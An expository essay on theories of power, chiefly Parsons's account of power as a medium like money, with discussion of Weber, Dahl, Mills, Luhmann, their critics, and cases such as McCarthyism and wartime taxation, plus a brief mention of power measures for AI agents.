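# Power as a circulating medium in Parsons and Luhmann, and formal measures of an agent's power

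## Two ways to think about power

In social theory, power usually means the ability of a person, group or state to get things done, often by getting other people to do them. In 1963 the American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued instead that power is a medium, a generalized symbol like money that circulates through a society and gets people to accept demands without a separate bargain each time. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann kept the idea of a medium and redefined power as a code of communication through which one party's choices become the starting points for another's. Both were more interested in why people accept demands at all than in who has more power, though neither denied that some people have more than others.

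A tax office writes to a shopkeeper asking for a certain sum by the end of January, and the shopkeeper grumbles and pays. One way to think about power here is to ask who has it. The clerk who sent the letter hardly does, since the clerk could not have demanded the same sum for personal use. The tax office, the finance minister, the parliament that passed the tax law and the voters who elected the parliament all have a better claim, though none of them has all the power. Another way is to ask what makes the demand work. The letter cannot force payment by itself, the shopkeeper has probably never met a bailiff, and the country's bailiffs could not visit every shop in the same month.

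Both questions now arise about AI systems, which help officials decide cases, run administrative routines and carry much of the communication between people. Should one ask how much power such a system has, or how its outputs come to bind anyone? Computer scientists ask the first question with measures like empowerment (how far an agent's actions can shape what it later observes) and attainable utility (how well it could achieve a given goal).

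### Power as something an actor has

Parsons was answering a long tradition, whose broadest definition of power comes from Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good". The political scientist James Read (2011) points out in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?* that this definition doesn't mention other people, let alone conflict with them. Riches and eloquence count as power just as threats do. By this standard, the tax office's power includes anything that helps it raise revenue, such as its files, its lawyers and the population's habit of paying.

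Max Weber, the German sociologist, located power in the relation between people. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined it as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. He found this definition too loose to be of much use, since almost any personal quality or set of circumstances might put someone in a position to do this. So he worked mainly with a narrower concept, *Herrschaft* ("imperative control" in the English translation), which is the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. In Weber's example, a big bank that forces other banks into a cartel because they have no better option only has influence over them. If its managers can give the other banks orders and expect obedience regardless of the content, the relation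 is one of command, like that of the tax office to the shopkeeper.

The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), tried to turn the idea into something one could measure. Suppose a man on a street corner commands all drivers to keep to the right, and they do. Nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers. Dahl's definition follows from the contrast: A has power over B insofar as A can get B to do what B would not have done otherwise. The amount of power is a difference between two probabilities:

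M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from Dahl leaves the chance at one in a hundred, so M is zero and Dahl has no power over Jones by that means. A threat to fail Jones raises the chance to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M is negative when a request makes the act less likely, as with a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn.

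Dahl held that a useful statement about A's power over B should give the base of that power (the resources A can draw on), the means by which A uses them, the scope of the responses A can produce, and the amount of power. With the tax demand, the base is the office's legal right to fine people and seize property, the means is the letter, the scope is payment, and the amount is how much the letter raises the chance that the shopkeeper pays. Dahl could get ten students to sit an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town, and the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. He thought that any answer to which of them had more power would be arbitrary, because there is no valid way to combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale. This is awkward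 for anyone who claims that the total power in a society is fixed, or that it can grow, because a total requires a common unit.

All three definitions attribute power to an actor and are meant to identify who has it. The shopkeeper's reasons for paying matter little in any of them. Hobbes counts any means, Weber's definition applies whatever the basis of the power, and Dahl describes the base of power as inert until somebody exploits it.

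### The zero-sum assumption

Parsons objected above all to the assumption that a society contains a fixed quantity of power, so that one actor can gain only what others lose. Game theorists call such a situation zero-sum. Parsons thought most writers had added this assumption, openly or tacitly, to definitions like these, and he named two of them, the political scientist Harold Lasswell and the sociologist C. Wright Mills.

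Hobbes's, Dahl's and Weber's definitions of power do not require one person to gain at another's expense. A person can obtain a future good, in Hobbes's sense, without taking it from anyone. A teacher who gets a pupil to read a book has power over the pupil in Dahl's sense, and the pupil may be better off for it. *Misinterpreting Dahl on Power* (2015) argues against Dahl's critics that his concept is not zero-sum and implies nothing about the preferences of the person being influenced. Weber's phrase "despite resistance" comes closest to requiring conflict, but his definition requires only that the actor could prevail if somebody resisted.

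The assumption has other sources. Hobbes, describing rivals rather than defining power, wrote in the *Elements of Law* that equal powers cancel out and that power is only "the excess of the power of one above that of another". The mercantilists, who shaped economic policy in early modern Europe, held that wealth and power were both zero-sum, and concluded that a nation grew rich by impoverishing its neighbours. The international relations theorist Robert Gilpin, writing in the 1970s, kept only their view of power. He held that two states can both get richer, but that one state's gain in power is necessarily the other's loss.

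Research methods also led scholars to treat power as zero-sum, although Dahl's definition was neutral on the question. To apply the definition, one must know what B would have done otherwise. Read argues that nearly everyone in the American debates about community power assumed that B would have followed B's own preferences or interests. They then looked for occasions when B acted against those preferences or interests. Open political contests, in which somebody loses, give the clearest data of this kind.

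Lasswell and his co-author Abraham Kaplan reached the zero-sum view more directly, through a narrow definition of power. In *Power and Society* (1950), as Read reports, they reserved the word "power" for cases in which somebody threatens "relatively severe sanctions" and the parties' interests or values directly conflict. They called milder effects on other people influence. This definition does not strictly imply that power is zero-sum, but it makes that view look obvious because any arrangement that leaves both sides more capable is called something else. The political scientist David Baldwin noted that A's ability to get B to do something can grow at the same time as B's ability to get A to do it, as when two rivals both acquire heavier weapons.

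Mills's view of power is less clear-cut than Parsons made it out to be. In *The Power Elite*, Mills (1956) argued that the people at the top of the big corporations, the federal government and the military had come to form a single elite, whose decisions governed the lives of people with no say in them. He defined the powerful much as Weber would have, as "those who are able to realize their will, even if others resist it". Parsons (1957) reviewed the book in *The Distribution of Power in American Society* and charged Mills with a zero-sum concept of power, in which power is only a means for one group to get what it wants by keeping another group from getting what it wants. Read credits Parsons with bringing the term "zero-sum" into the literature on power.

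But Mills also wrote that the means of power in the hands of decision-makers had "increased enormously" in all three domains, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed stock. He did not treat power as a personal possession either, arguing that the hundred most powerful Americans would be powerless without their institutional positions. He shared with the zero-sum writers the question of who holds power and at whose expense, which still applies if the total can grow. As Read says, Parsons could be right about the nature of power and Mills could still be right that a small group in America was gaining it at everyone else's expense.

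### What makes the demand work

Parsons (1902–1979) spent his career at Harvard. Scott (2017), in *Parsons's Critique of the Power Elite Thesis*, calls him the great systematic theorist of modern sociology and says that he used theory to understand actual societies, above all the contemporary United States. Luhmann (1927–1998) came to sociology from public administration. He trained as a lawyer, worked at a higher administrative court in Lüneburg and then served in the culture ministry of Lower Saxony from 1955 to 1962. According to the biographical essay *Niklas Luhmann*, he won a stipend to Harvard's centre for public administration and spent 1960–1 there, studying mostly with Parsons in the Department of Social Relations. He later developed a theory that rivalled Parsons's.

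Parsons and Luhmann both start from the social system, a pattern of social life that persists while the people in it come and go. A tax office is still the same office after its whole staff has been replaced. Parsons thought social systems consisted of actions, while Luhmann came to think they consisted of communications and that people were outside them.

Parsons held that any society has to deal with four problems, and he assigned each to a subsystem. The economy obtains and produces resources. The polity sets collective goals and mobilizes people and resources to reach them. The integrative system, which includes shared norms and much of the law, keeps the members of a society working together. Pattern maintenance, the job of families and schools among others, passes on the values that the other subsystems depend on. Parsons defined the subsystems by function, so a single organization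 can serve several. A state school, for example, teaches values and trains workers. He gave each subsystem its own medium, with money in the economy and power in the polity.

Parsons and Luhmann modeled power on money. A banknote stands for the value of goods but has no practical use of its own. Bakers accept it because they expect millers to accept it, and millers expect the same of farmers. This spares everyone from barter, in which a baker who wants shoes has to find a cobbler who wants bread. Parsons argued that power does for binding obligations roughly what money does for goods. Luhmann took from the comparison the idea of a symbol that makes people likely to accept what they might well have refused.

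A tax demand is also backed by sanctions and legitimacy. A sanction is a promised benefit or threatened harm attached to a demand, so a discount for early payment is a positive sanction and a fine for late payment is a negative one. Legitimacy is the acceptance that whoever makes the demand has a right to make it. Weber had already argued that a system of command needs both. He thought that habit, calculation, affection and principle all lead people to obey, but that even together they are not reliable enough, so rulers normally also cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. He distinguished legal, traditional and charismatic grounds for that belief. The tax office relies on legal grounds. The shopkeeper owes obedience to an impersonal order of rules, and to the clerk only within the clerk's official authority, so the clerk cannot ask for the car.

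For Weber, to obey is to take the content of a command as the basis for one's own action, whatever one thinks of its merits. The shopkeeper may consider the tax idiotic and still obey. Weber also warned that people feign loyalty out of self-interest, or submit because they see no alternative. The tax office cannot tell from a bank transfer whether someone paid out of conviction or fear, so anyone who claims that a demand rests on legitimacy needs evidence beyond compliance.

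Sanctions and legitimacy leave a problem that Parsons and Luhmann both considered basic and called double contingency. Each of two parties could act differently, and each depends on what the other will do. The German article *»Die Soziologie steckt in einer Theoriekrise«* (2015) explains that Parsons used "contingent" to mean "dependent on". What one party gets out of an encounter depends on the other's action, which itself depends on the first party's. Vanderstraeten, in *Parsons, Luhmann and the Theorem of Double Contingency*, describes the resulting circle, in which both sides know that both know that either could act differently, so neither can commit until the other has. The tax office can chase defaulters only if most people pay without being chased, and many shopkeepers will pay only if they expect the office to chase defaulters.

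*Systems Theory as an Alternative to Action Theory* (2000) describes double contingency as the elementary situation from which Parsons hoped to prove that social order is possible. His answer relied on norms and symbols that the parties already share. Luhmann devoted a chapter to the problem in *Social Systems* (1995; first published in German in 1984). He used a stronger sense of contingency, in which whatever either party does could have turned out differently, and he did not assume a prior consensus. A medium such as money or power helps in both versions because it makes one response far more likely than the others before either party has to guess.

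Parsons and Luhmann both call the parties to an encounter "ego" and "alter", but in Parsons's writing on power ego makes the demand, while in Luhmann's ego receives it. The tax office is therefore ego for Parsons and alter for Luhmann. Luhmann reversed the terms because he held that communication happens only when somebody understands it, and he called the one who understands "ego". The terms "power-holder", for whoever issues a demand, and "subordinate", for whoever receives it, fit both theories.

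## Parsons's definition of power as a medium

Parsons set out his theory in "On the Concept of Political Power" (*Proceedings of the American Philosophical Society*, 1963). Besides rejecting the zero-sum assumption, he objected that writers since Hobbes had used "power" for almost any means of getting one's way. He also objected that they kept arguing about whether power rests on coercion or consent, as if it had to be one or the other. He defined power more narrowly, as one of several specific mechanisms for changing what people do, and argued that it needs both consent and the possibility of coercion.

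Parsons defined power as a "generalized capacity to secure the performance of binding obligations" by the members of a collectivity, his term for any group that can make decisions on behalf of all its members. The obligations must be legitimate because of their bearing on the group's goals. If someone refuses to meet them, people must be able to presume that negative sanctions will follow, whoever applies them. The state is the most important collectivity, but companies, universities and trade unions also qualify, so all of them have a political side.

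### The parts of the definition

A capacity is generalized when it doesn't depend on one particular sanction. A man who holds a compromising photograph of a shopkeeper can get something only out of that shopkeeper, and only while the photograph is secret. The tax office can demand payment, records or a corrected return from anyone in the country. Parsons likened the difference to that between barter and buying with money, and he did not count getting one's way through a single specific threat as a use of power.

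A binding obligation is a duty that others may insist on. Parsons thought that groups need such duties because they have to plan for future circumstances. A fire brigade, for example, would be unreliable if its members decided at each fire whether to turn out. Anyone who treats a duty as binding accepts that somebody should act against people who neglect it, so Parsons did not have to add sanctions separately.

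Parsons derived the need for legitimacy from the comparison with money. A shopkeeper who complies with a tax demand is in much the same position as the baker who takes a banknote. The shopkeeper gives up something the state can use, and in return gets only the expectation that he can call on other people's obligations on other occasions, for instance when his shop catches fire or a customer won't pay. He will accept this willingly only if he thinks the arrangement is rightful, so power depends on legitimacy much as a currency depends on confidence.

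For an obligation to be legitimate, the definition also requires that an official be able to justify it by how it contributes to one of the group's goals. Taxes qualify because they pay for roads and courts.

The presumption of enforcement is a weaker condition than actual enforcement. The tax office may employ no bailiffs of its own, and the shopkeeper may not know who would enforce payment. Parsons specified "situational" sanctions, which change a person's circumstances, as a fine does, to distinguish them from sanctions that work on the conscience, which belong to a different mechanism.

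### Four ways to change what someone does

Parsons classified the ways one party can deliberately change what another would otherwise have done. He asked whether the first party changes the other's situation or tries to change the other's intentions without changing the situation, and whether the sanction is positive or negative. These two distinctions give four methods, and he matched a medium to each.

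| | Positive sanction | Negative sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the other's situation | Inducement (medium: money) | Coercion (medium: power) |
| Acting on the other's intentions | Persuasion (medium: influence) | Activation of commitments (medium: value commitments) |

Suppose a town council wants a shopkeeper to clear the snow outside his shop. It can offer him twenty pounds, which is inducement, or threaten him with a fine, which is coercion. It can also leave his situation as it is and use persuasion, arguing that a clear pavement brings in customers. The sanction is then the council's approval of his good sense. Or it can use what Parsons called the activation of commitments, reminding him that he promised at the last traders' meeting to look after the street. If he still refuses, he faces disapproval and perhaps guilt.

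A medium replaces the particular reward, threat or reason with a symbol. The council could offer the shopkeeper coal, but money is also useful to people who don't need coal. It could threaten to dig up the road outside his door, but with lawful orders it doesn't have to devise a threat for each shop. Influence replaces particular reasons, as when a patient takes a doctor's advice without reading the medical trials behind it. An appeal to value commitments, such as good citizenship, can move people who never promised anything specific. Parsons discussed influence in a separate article in 1963 and value commitments in another in 1968.

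When any of these methods works, Dahl's measure M is above zero. Parsons noted that they all fit Dahl's concept of power, but he reserved the word for one of them. Even then, he thought it inadequate to call power simply the medium of coercion, because people usually obey a legitimate order before anyone has threatened them.

The table makes Parsons's theory look more orderly than it is. The sociologist John Scott (2020) calls the scheme incomplete and inconsistent, and would replace the odd phrase "activation of value commitments" with "exhortation". His more serious criticism is that Parsons confused the symbol with the kind of control that people exercise through it. Scott argues that Parsons described the medium for money but left the kind of control unclear, and did the reverse for political power. In Scott's own version, warranted sanctions are the symbols that express authority. The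 criticism seems right, because a binding decision is the closest equivalent to a coin in Parsons's account, yet the person who receives one can't pass it on to someone else.

### Promises and threats

Money and power also differ in whether the user has to follow through when people comply or when they refuse. Say the council offers a thousand shopkeepers £20 each to clear their pavements. If 990 do it, the council owes £19,800. If it threatens them with a fine instead and 990 comply, it has ten people to pursue. If only 500 comply, the offer costs only £10,000, but the threat leaves the council with 500 people to pursue.

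Parsons described a basic asymmetry between positive and negative sanctions. Someone who promises a reward must deliver it once the other party complies, whereas someone who makes a threat must hold back if the other party complies and act only if they refuse. A power-holder who does nothing after a refusal shows that the threat was never serious. Negative sanctions are therefore mainly a means of prevention, and they work best when nobody has to use them. This is also why power-holders can make many more demands than they could enforce at once, and Parsons built his theory of power credit on this fact.

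Inducement and coercion each have an extreme form in which the other party has no decision to make. For inducement it is a gift that the recipient cannot decline, and for coercion it is what Parsons called compulsion, as when the police tow away a badly parked car without first warning its owner. Both may affect later behaviour, because the recipient of the gift may feel obliged to give something in return and the owner of the car may learn to park properly. But compulsion is of little use for getting people to do things that need their cooperation, such as keeping honest accounts.

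### Force as gold, authority as property

Parsons thought physical force backs power much as gold backed the dollar. In 1963 the United States still exchanged dollars for gold, though only with foreign governments and central banks. Gold is durable and holds a lot of value in a small space, and strangers will accept it even where there is no common law or government. Force is the most effective deterrent under those same conditions. In Hobbes's state of nature, the safest party would be the one with enough force to meet any threat of force from others.

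But an economy that used only gold would be primitive, and so would a political order whose only sanction was the threat of violence. Parsons called force too blunt an instrument for coordinating a complex organization. It can keep people out of a building, but it is a poor way to run an accounts department. Advanced economies mostly use money that is worth little in itself, just as advanced polities mostly use orders that people obey without a show of force. Gold and force stay in reserve as long as people trust these symbols.

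Once people question a power-holder's legitimacy, the power-holder looks for more secure ways of getting compliance. These have to work whether or not the subordinate accepts the demand, so they have to fit that subordinate's fears and circumstances. They become less general as they become more forceful. The most forceful is violence, which needs no legitimacy. Parsons argued that a power-holder who resorts to violence is no longer using power, just as a trader who barters with lumps of gold is no longer using money.

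The parallel between gold and force isn't exact, because gold backs a promise and force backs a threat. Gold works as a reserve because people want it and will accept it, whereas force works because they want to avoid it. A government that hands over gold is honouring its notes, but one that sends in the army has usually failed to get its orders obeyed.

Parsons also compares authority to property. Property is a set of rights to hold, use and sell things, and money is one of the things people hold under those rights. Authority is likewise a set of rights that belong to a position in an organization, including the right to acquire and use power. In Parsons's terms, authority does not circulate as power does. The tax commissioner uses power with each decision, but does so under the authority of the office. A commissioner who resigns gives up that authority without abolishing it, just as someone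 who gives away a house does not give away the institution of property.

Property and authority were once much harder to tell apart. Parsons gives the example of the feudal landlord, who owned the land and also had jurisdiction over the people on it. A modern landowner may collect rent from tenants but can't try them for theft. Parsons saw this separation as part of a long process in which money and power each became more specialized.

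### What crosses the boundaries of the polity

David Baldwin (1971), who went on to question how far power resembles money, describes Parsons as treating politics as a process of social exchange. In the economy, firms pay workers, the workers spend their wages on goods, and the money returns to firms. Parsons looked for similar circuits between the polity and the other subsystems of society.

One circuit connects the polity with the integrative system, here meaning the groups and loyalties that make up the public. Voters give leaders general political support, and leaders accept general responsibility for governing. Groups also press specific demands to advance their interests, and the polity responds with specific policy decisions. Power leaves the polity as binding decisions and returns as support. Influence moves the opposite way, from groups arguing for their demands to the leaders, and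 then back to the groups.

Imagine the shopkeeper votes for a party that promises to act on flooding. His vote is a small contribution to a general grant of support, not a purchase of a flood wall, and he can't withdraw it the next morning. But it is already a little power in Parsons's sense, because the election rules make the combined result binding on everyone, including those who voted for the other side. The winners can now make binding decisions. Traders in the low-lying streets ask for a wall, farmers upstream ask for the money to go elsewhere, and the new government has to choose. Suppose it decides to build the wall and pay for it with a levy on businesses. The shopkeeper receives a demand for the levy. At the next election, he considers both the wall and the levy when deciding whom to support.

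A similar circuit links the polity with the economy. The river authority needs an engineer to build the wall and advertises the job. It offers a salary and what Parsons called an opportunity for effectiveness. The engineer will have a staff, equipment and the right to instruct contractors, none of which she could get by herself. In return she commits her services. She can turn the job down before she signs the contract, but afterwards the authority can insist that she turn up and follow instructions. She, in turn, can insist on things such as access to the site. Power goes out with the opportunity and returns with the commitment to serve, while money moves in the opposite direction.

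Parsons attached some importance to the freedom people have at these boundaries. They can choose whether to support a party or take a job, but obligations inside an organization are binding. This is a large part of why he thought power could rest on consent and still involve coercion.

Read finds the voters' role in this rather limited. They create power for the government and then obey it, which he considers closer to Hobbes than to democracy. He also thinks Parsons left it unclear whether citizens who bind themselves are empowering themselves or somebody else. In the example, the shopkeeper has a say in who decides on the wall, but it is harder to tell whether he has gained any power of his own.

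### Why power is hierarchical

Power doesn't add up the way money does. Money lies on a single scale, and a pound buys the same amount whoever holds it, so a thousand shopkeepers with ten pounds each can outbid a minister with nine thousand. But if fifty tax clerks allow an exemption and the commissioner rules it out, the commissioner's decision stands.

Parsons traced the difference to the fact that decisions are binding. Two bids for the same house can both be valid offers, and the seller picks one. But if one official binds the shopkeeper to open on Sundays and another binds him to close, he can't do both, so an organization needs a rule about which decision takes precedence. Parsons therefore described A's legitimate power over B as A's right to make decisions that take precedence over B's for the sake of the whole organization's effectiveness.

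Parsons did not think that precedence usually means overcoming resistance. In his example, the American Commissioner of Internal Revenue rules that taxpayers may not claim exemptions that some tax offices had thought available. The ruling need not cause a quarrel, and it settles the terms on which revenue agents and taxpayers make their own decisions. Parsons saw open resistance as a sign that people had not fully accepted the higher authority, or that its holder had exceeded its proper limits.

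Several things limit this hierarchy. In a democratic election, each vote counts the same. Constitutional government also binds the highest offices to rules, so subordinates can invoke their superiors' obligations. The shopkeeper can take the tax office to court and may win. A hierarchy of authority also ends at the boundary of its organization. The French finance minister ranks far above a British tax clerk in public affairs but can't overrule the clerk.

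### A robber, an occupying army and an unpopular tax

A robber points a gun at a shopkeeper and demands the money in the till. The robber has a great deal of power by Dahl's measure, since the shopkeeper was very unlikely to hand over the money otherwise. For Parsons this is coercion, because the shopkeeper has no obligation to pay, nobody appeals to a common goal, and the robber can compel the shopkeeper only while he points the gun. Parsons wrote that a threat without legitimation "should not properly be called the use of power at all". The robber may still have power in Parsons's sense over the other members of his gang, if they accept his orders as the proper way to run their joint operation.

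An occupying army involves both power and coercion, since its officers have power over their soldiers and its patrols coerce the inhabitants. But occupiers rarely have enough soldiers to administer a country by patrol. When Germany occupied Denmark in 1940, it left the Danish government and police in place, and most Danes went on obeying Danish officials whose right to give orders they accepted. The Germans coerced the government and relied on its power over everyone else. In August 1943 the government refused German demands that included the death penalty for sabotage, and the Germans declared martial law. Parsons's account fits this case well because it distinguishes coercion of the government from the government's power over the population, and predicts what happens when occupiers can no longer rely on that power.

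An unpopular but lawful tax is the easiest of the three cases to classify. Parsons required people to accept the obligation as rightful, but they may still dislike it. The shopkeeper may hate the flood levy and think the wall belongs somewhere else, but the levy satisfies every part of the definition as long as he accepts that parliament may impose taxes for public purposes.

The levy is a harder case if the wall protects only land owned by the governing party's friends. The demand is still lawful, and the shopkeeper still thinks he ought to pay. Parsons would presumably have to call the demand a use of power in pursuit of a collective goal.

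### Whether legitimacy belongs in the definition

Anthony Giddens based an objection on cases like this in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968). He thought Parsons's treatment was at least as partisan as the coercion theories it was meant to replace, and that it dismissed most of their claims as unimportant or ignored them. Steven Lukes quotes the central passage with approval in *Power* (2021, first published in 1974). Giddens wrote that authoritative decisions very often serve sectional interests and that the most radical conflicts in a society come from struggles for power. Parsons's definition excludes both facts, at least as facts about power. It also assumes that collective goals already exist, when they may result from bargaining between parties of very unequal strength.

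Lukes adds that Parsons achieved this "by definitional fiat". Coercion, exploitation and manipulation stop being forms of power and then drop out of the theory. Read says, in more practical terms, that Parsons can't distinguish power used for shared goals from power used for a privileged group's interests in the name of the whole. Read points to the sociologist Michael Mann, who drew on Parsons in a speculative reconstruction of the rise of the first states around 3000 BC. Those states could do things that no earlier society could, but Mann thought that most of their people were left worse off and stayed because they had no way out.

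Parsons had an answer to the charge of fiat. He admitted in the article that most political theorists would count a bare threat of force as power, and said that he wanted to draw the line elsewhere and see what followed. His theory still includes coercion, which has its own place in the table, and he describes when power-holders fall back on it. Lukes also draws a line, but in a different place. He defines power as affecting people contrary to their interests, and classes cooperation without a conflict of interests as influence. Applying his definition requires knowing what people's interests are, which he concedes is partly a value judgement, but it is no easier to know which goals are really collective, as Parsons's definition requires.

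The best reply to Giddens in Parsons's text is the passage on constitutional government. Power-holders can't make a demand legitimate just by announcing that it serves the public. They are also subject to rules, which other people can use to test their decisions. This deals with an official who breaks the law to help a friend. It does much less about a group that controls the legislature and can write the law to suit itself without breaking any rules. Giddens thought the two schools really disagreed about how shared values come into being and how consensus lasts. The 1963 definition does not answer his objection on that point.

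Giddens later conceded some ground. By 1984, Read reports, he held that whether power serves sectional interests has no bearing on how to define it. He didn't abandon the question of where collective goals come from, but his later view suggests that a definition of power is the wrong place to settle it.

François Chazel raised a different objection in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence* (1964), published the year after Parsons's article. He argued that power is a concrete capacity that rests on the command of force and exists before it has legal recognition. A conqueror can rule for years before anyone accepts his right to do so. Chazel also argued that power creates a relation of its own, between superior and subordinate, rather than being an instrument that people use within their relations, as they use money.

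Parsons's comparison with gold is a partial answer to the point about the conqueror. Gold was valuable before anyone minted it, and Parsons could likewise agree that many states began with force. He would insist only that once people accept the ruler's orders as binding, the ruler can coordinate far more than soldiers could extort. The point about hierarchy is harder to answer. Parsons could say that authority, rather than power, establishes who is superior to whom. But if offices fix whose decisions take precedence before any power circulates, then much of people's obedience comes from a standing relation that has no close counterpart in the use of money.

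## Whether the total amount of power can grow

Parsons granted that within any single hierarchy, power can only pass from one person to another, because offices settle whose decisions take precedence. When a minister demotes the tax commissioner and promotes a deputy, the deputy gains what the commissioner loses. Parsons also granted this for routine politics, in which voters give support, leaders make exactly the decisions their supporters asked for, and nobody takes on new duties. He called this a circular flow, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for an economy that repeats itself year after year. In such a polity, traders in the low-lying streets get a flood wall only if farmers upstream go without something.

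Parsons objected to treating the total amount of power in a society as fixed. A household with a fixed income can't spend the same pound on both coal and shoes, but that doesn't mean the amount of money in the country is fixed.

### How a bank adds to the money supply

Suppose the shopkeepers of a town deposit £100,000 in a bank and can withdraw it whenever the bank is open. The bank knows from experience that they rarely want more than a fifth of it at once, so it keeps £20,000 in the vault and lends £80,000 to a builder for two years. The shopkeepers can still spend their £100,000 and the builder can spend £80,000, which makes £180,000 in total. Parsons said that the same dollars do "double duty". If the builder pays a brickmaker, who puts the money back in the bank, the bank can lend four-fifths of that as well. After many rounds, total deposits approach £500,000. In practice a bank often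 makes the loan first, by crediting the borrower's account, but lending adds to the money supply either way.

The bank could never pay all its depositors at once. Every bank is insolvent by that standard, but it stays open because the depositors don't all withdraw their money at the same time. The loan also has to be binding, because the builder wouldn't risk starting the foundations if the bank could demand the money back next week.

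### Votes as deposits

Parsons thought that voters deposit support with their leaders much as people deposit money in a bank, and that they can withdraw it at the next election. Because the support isn't tied to particular decisions, leaders can commit the group to things that no bloc of voters asked for in advance.

Parsons argued that influence can be used to add to the total supply of power. For example, after a flood, many people in a town may feel that something ought to be done, though nobody has a duty to do it. The mayor brings engineers to public meetings and persuades people that only a wall along the whole river will help. The council then passes a levy and gives the river authority the right to dig up gardens. The townspeople now have new duties on top of their existing ones, such as paying other taxes and serving on juries. The mayor depends on influence to create power, much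 as a bank depends on power to create money, because its loans are binding contracts.

The wall won't be ready by the next election because the river authority first has to hire people and draw up plans, so voters must be willing to wait. Parsons compared this to investment. He thought political credit was especially large in foreign policy, and also important for things like scientific research, which few voters demand. Read illustrates the process with the New Deal, the expansion of the American government's role in the economy in the 1930s.

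### Inflation and deflation

Just as a bank can lend too much, leaders can cause power inflation by making commitments without building the organization to fulfil them. Their orders look the same as before but get less done. Prohibition is a good example, though Parsons did not use it. In 1920 the United States banned the making and sale of alcohol but at first hired only about 1,500 federal agents to enforce the ban on more than 100 million people.

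Power deflation resembles a run on a bank. People stop trusting others to meet their obligations and rush to call in commitments that nobody could honour all at once. Leaders then have to rely more on specific threats and eventually on force.

Parsons gave no equation for this, so these numbers are only an illustration. An administration has 20,000 orders in force and can enforce 1,000 of them a month.

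| Share of orders resisted | Obeyed willingly | Needing enforcement | Enforced | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,600 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 5% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 18,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 |

The administration has the same staff in every row. At 2 percent resistance, it has more bailiffs than it needs. At 10 percent, anyone who resists has an even chance of getting away with it. If their neighbours notice and resistance rises to 20 percent, the chance becomes three in four, which tempts still more people to resist.

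Inflation makes the administration more fragile. Suppose the government raises the number of orders to 50,000 without hiring anyone. Resistance to 2 percent of orders now takes up all 1,000 enforcements, whereas before the administration could cope with 5 percent.

The spiral isn't inevitable. Some people pay because they think they should, whatever their neighbours do. The administration can also announce that it will always pursue the largest debts first. The largest debtors then have no reason to refuse to pay, and once they pay, the bailiffs can pursue the next largest debts.

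### McCarthyism as a run on the bank

In February 1950 Joseph McCarthy, a Republican senator from Wisconsin, claimed that Communists were working in the State Department. For the next four years he and his allies accused officials, teachers and scientists of disloyalty. Parsons interpreted the episode as a deflationary spiral. The United States had quickly taken on huge commitments abroad, and the Communist victory in China and the Korean War had shaken many Americans' confidence in the people managing those commitments.

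A government has claims on its citizens' loyalty that it calls in only in emergencies. A scientist in an army laboratory can also be loyal to a family, a church and a university, and ordinarily nobody asks which comes first. According to Parsons, McCarthy's supporters wanted people in responsible positions to renounce every loyalty, even to relatives, that might compete with loyalty to the nation. This was like demanding that a bank turn all its loans into cash at once. No society could meet this demand without ruining the other commitments that people's work and lives depend on.

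Parsons thought the damage began with influence and spread to power. In his companion article, *The Concept of Influence*, he argued that influence can expand through credit too, and that belonging to the same group backs influence as gold backs money, because people tend to believe somebody who is one of them. A charge of disloyalty attacks this shared membership, and anyone who defended the accused risked being accused next. Suspicion spread from diplomats to the whole Democratic Party and then to the army. Voters and colleagues withdrew support from leaders under suspicion, which reduced what those leaders could commit others to do.

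In the spring of 1954 millions watched McCarthy bully witnesses at televised hearings about the army, and Senator Ralph Flanders attacked him on the Senate floor. The Senate condemned McCarthy that December. Parsons took the widening circle of suspicion and the abrupt end of McCarthyism as the two clearest signs of a panic. This reading fits a footnote in his review of *The Power Elite*, where he wrote that Mills seriously exaggerated how much the McCarthyites would harm the State Department in the long run.

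This account of how mistrust spreads is convincing. It is less convincing about the sudden end, which was mainly the end of McCarthy's own career. President Truman had started a loyalty programme for federal employees in 1947, before McCarthy was famous, and loyalty investigations continued after McCarthy's fall. John Service, a China specialist whom the State Department dismissed in 1951, got his job back only after the Supreme Court ruled for him in 1957.

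The claim that total power fell is also hard to support. During the Korean War the government more than tripled military spending and drafted about 1.5 million men, and most people paid their taxes and reported for duty. Meanwhile, diplomats had good reason to keep quiet about China. The government could therefore secure more obligations of some kinds while its officials had less freedom to take political risks. Parsons offered no way to weigh that gain against that loss.

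### What would show that total power had grown

Dahl warned that there is no valid scale for adding up different kinds of power. But we can sometimes tell that the total has grown without adding it up. If a town can do everything it could do before and can also build a flood wall, its capacity has increased by any measure. It is harder to tell when a group gains one ability and loses another, as the American government did in the early 1950s.

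New laws are poor evidence that total power has grown, because inflation also produces them. Better evidence is that people perform the new duties and keep performing the old ones. If a government needs many more police to get the same obedience, it has probably lost power in Parsons's sense. It also matters whether another body has lost the ability that the government gained, as when a ministry takes over schools that towns used to run.

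The American income tax during the Second World War meets these standards well. About 4 million people owed federal income tax in 1939, and more than 40 million did by 1945. The Treasury tried to persuade people to pay, and commissioned a film in which Donald Duck fills in his tax return. The government could now equip an army on a scale that had been impossible a few years earlier. If power is zero-sum, someone else must have held this power before. That holder is hard to identify, because the workers who lost part of their wages had never had the power to equip an army themselves. The gain against Germany was relative, since the value of an army depends on the enemy's army, but Parsons's claim concerned what a society can do with its own members' commitments.

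The tax is weaker evidence that trust produced the growth. From 1943 employers deducted it from wages before paying workers, which made it much harder to refuse. Parsons could reply that building the organization to collect tax this way is part of creating power. Still, the revenue figures alone can't separate the effect of the Donald Duck film from the effect of payroll deduction.

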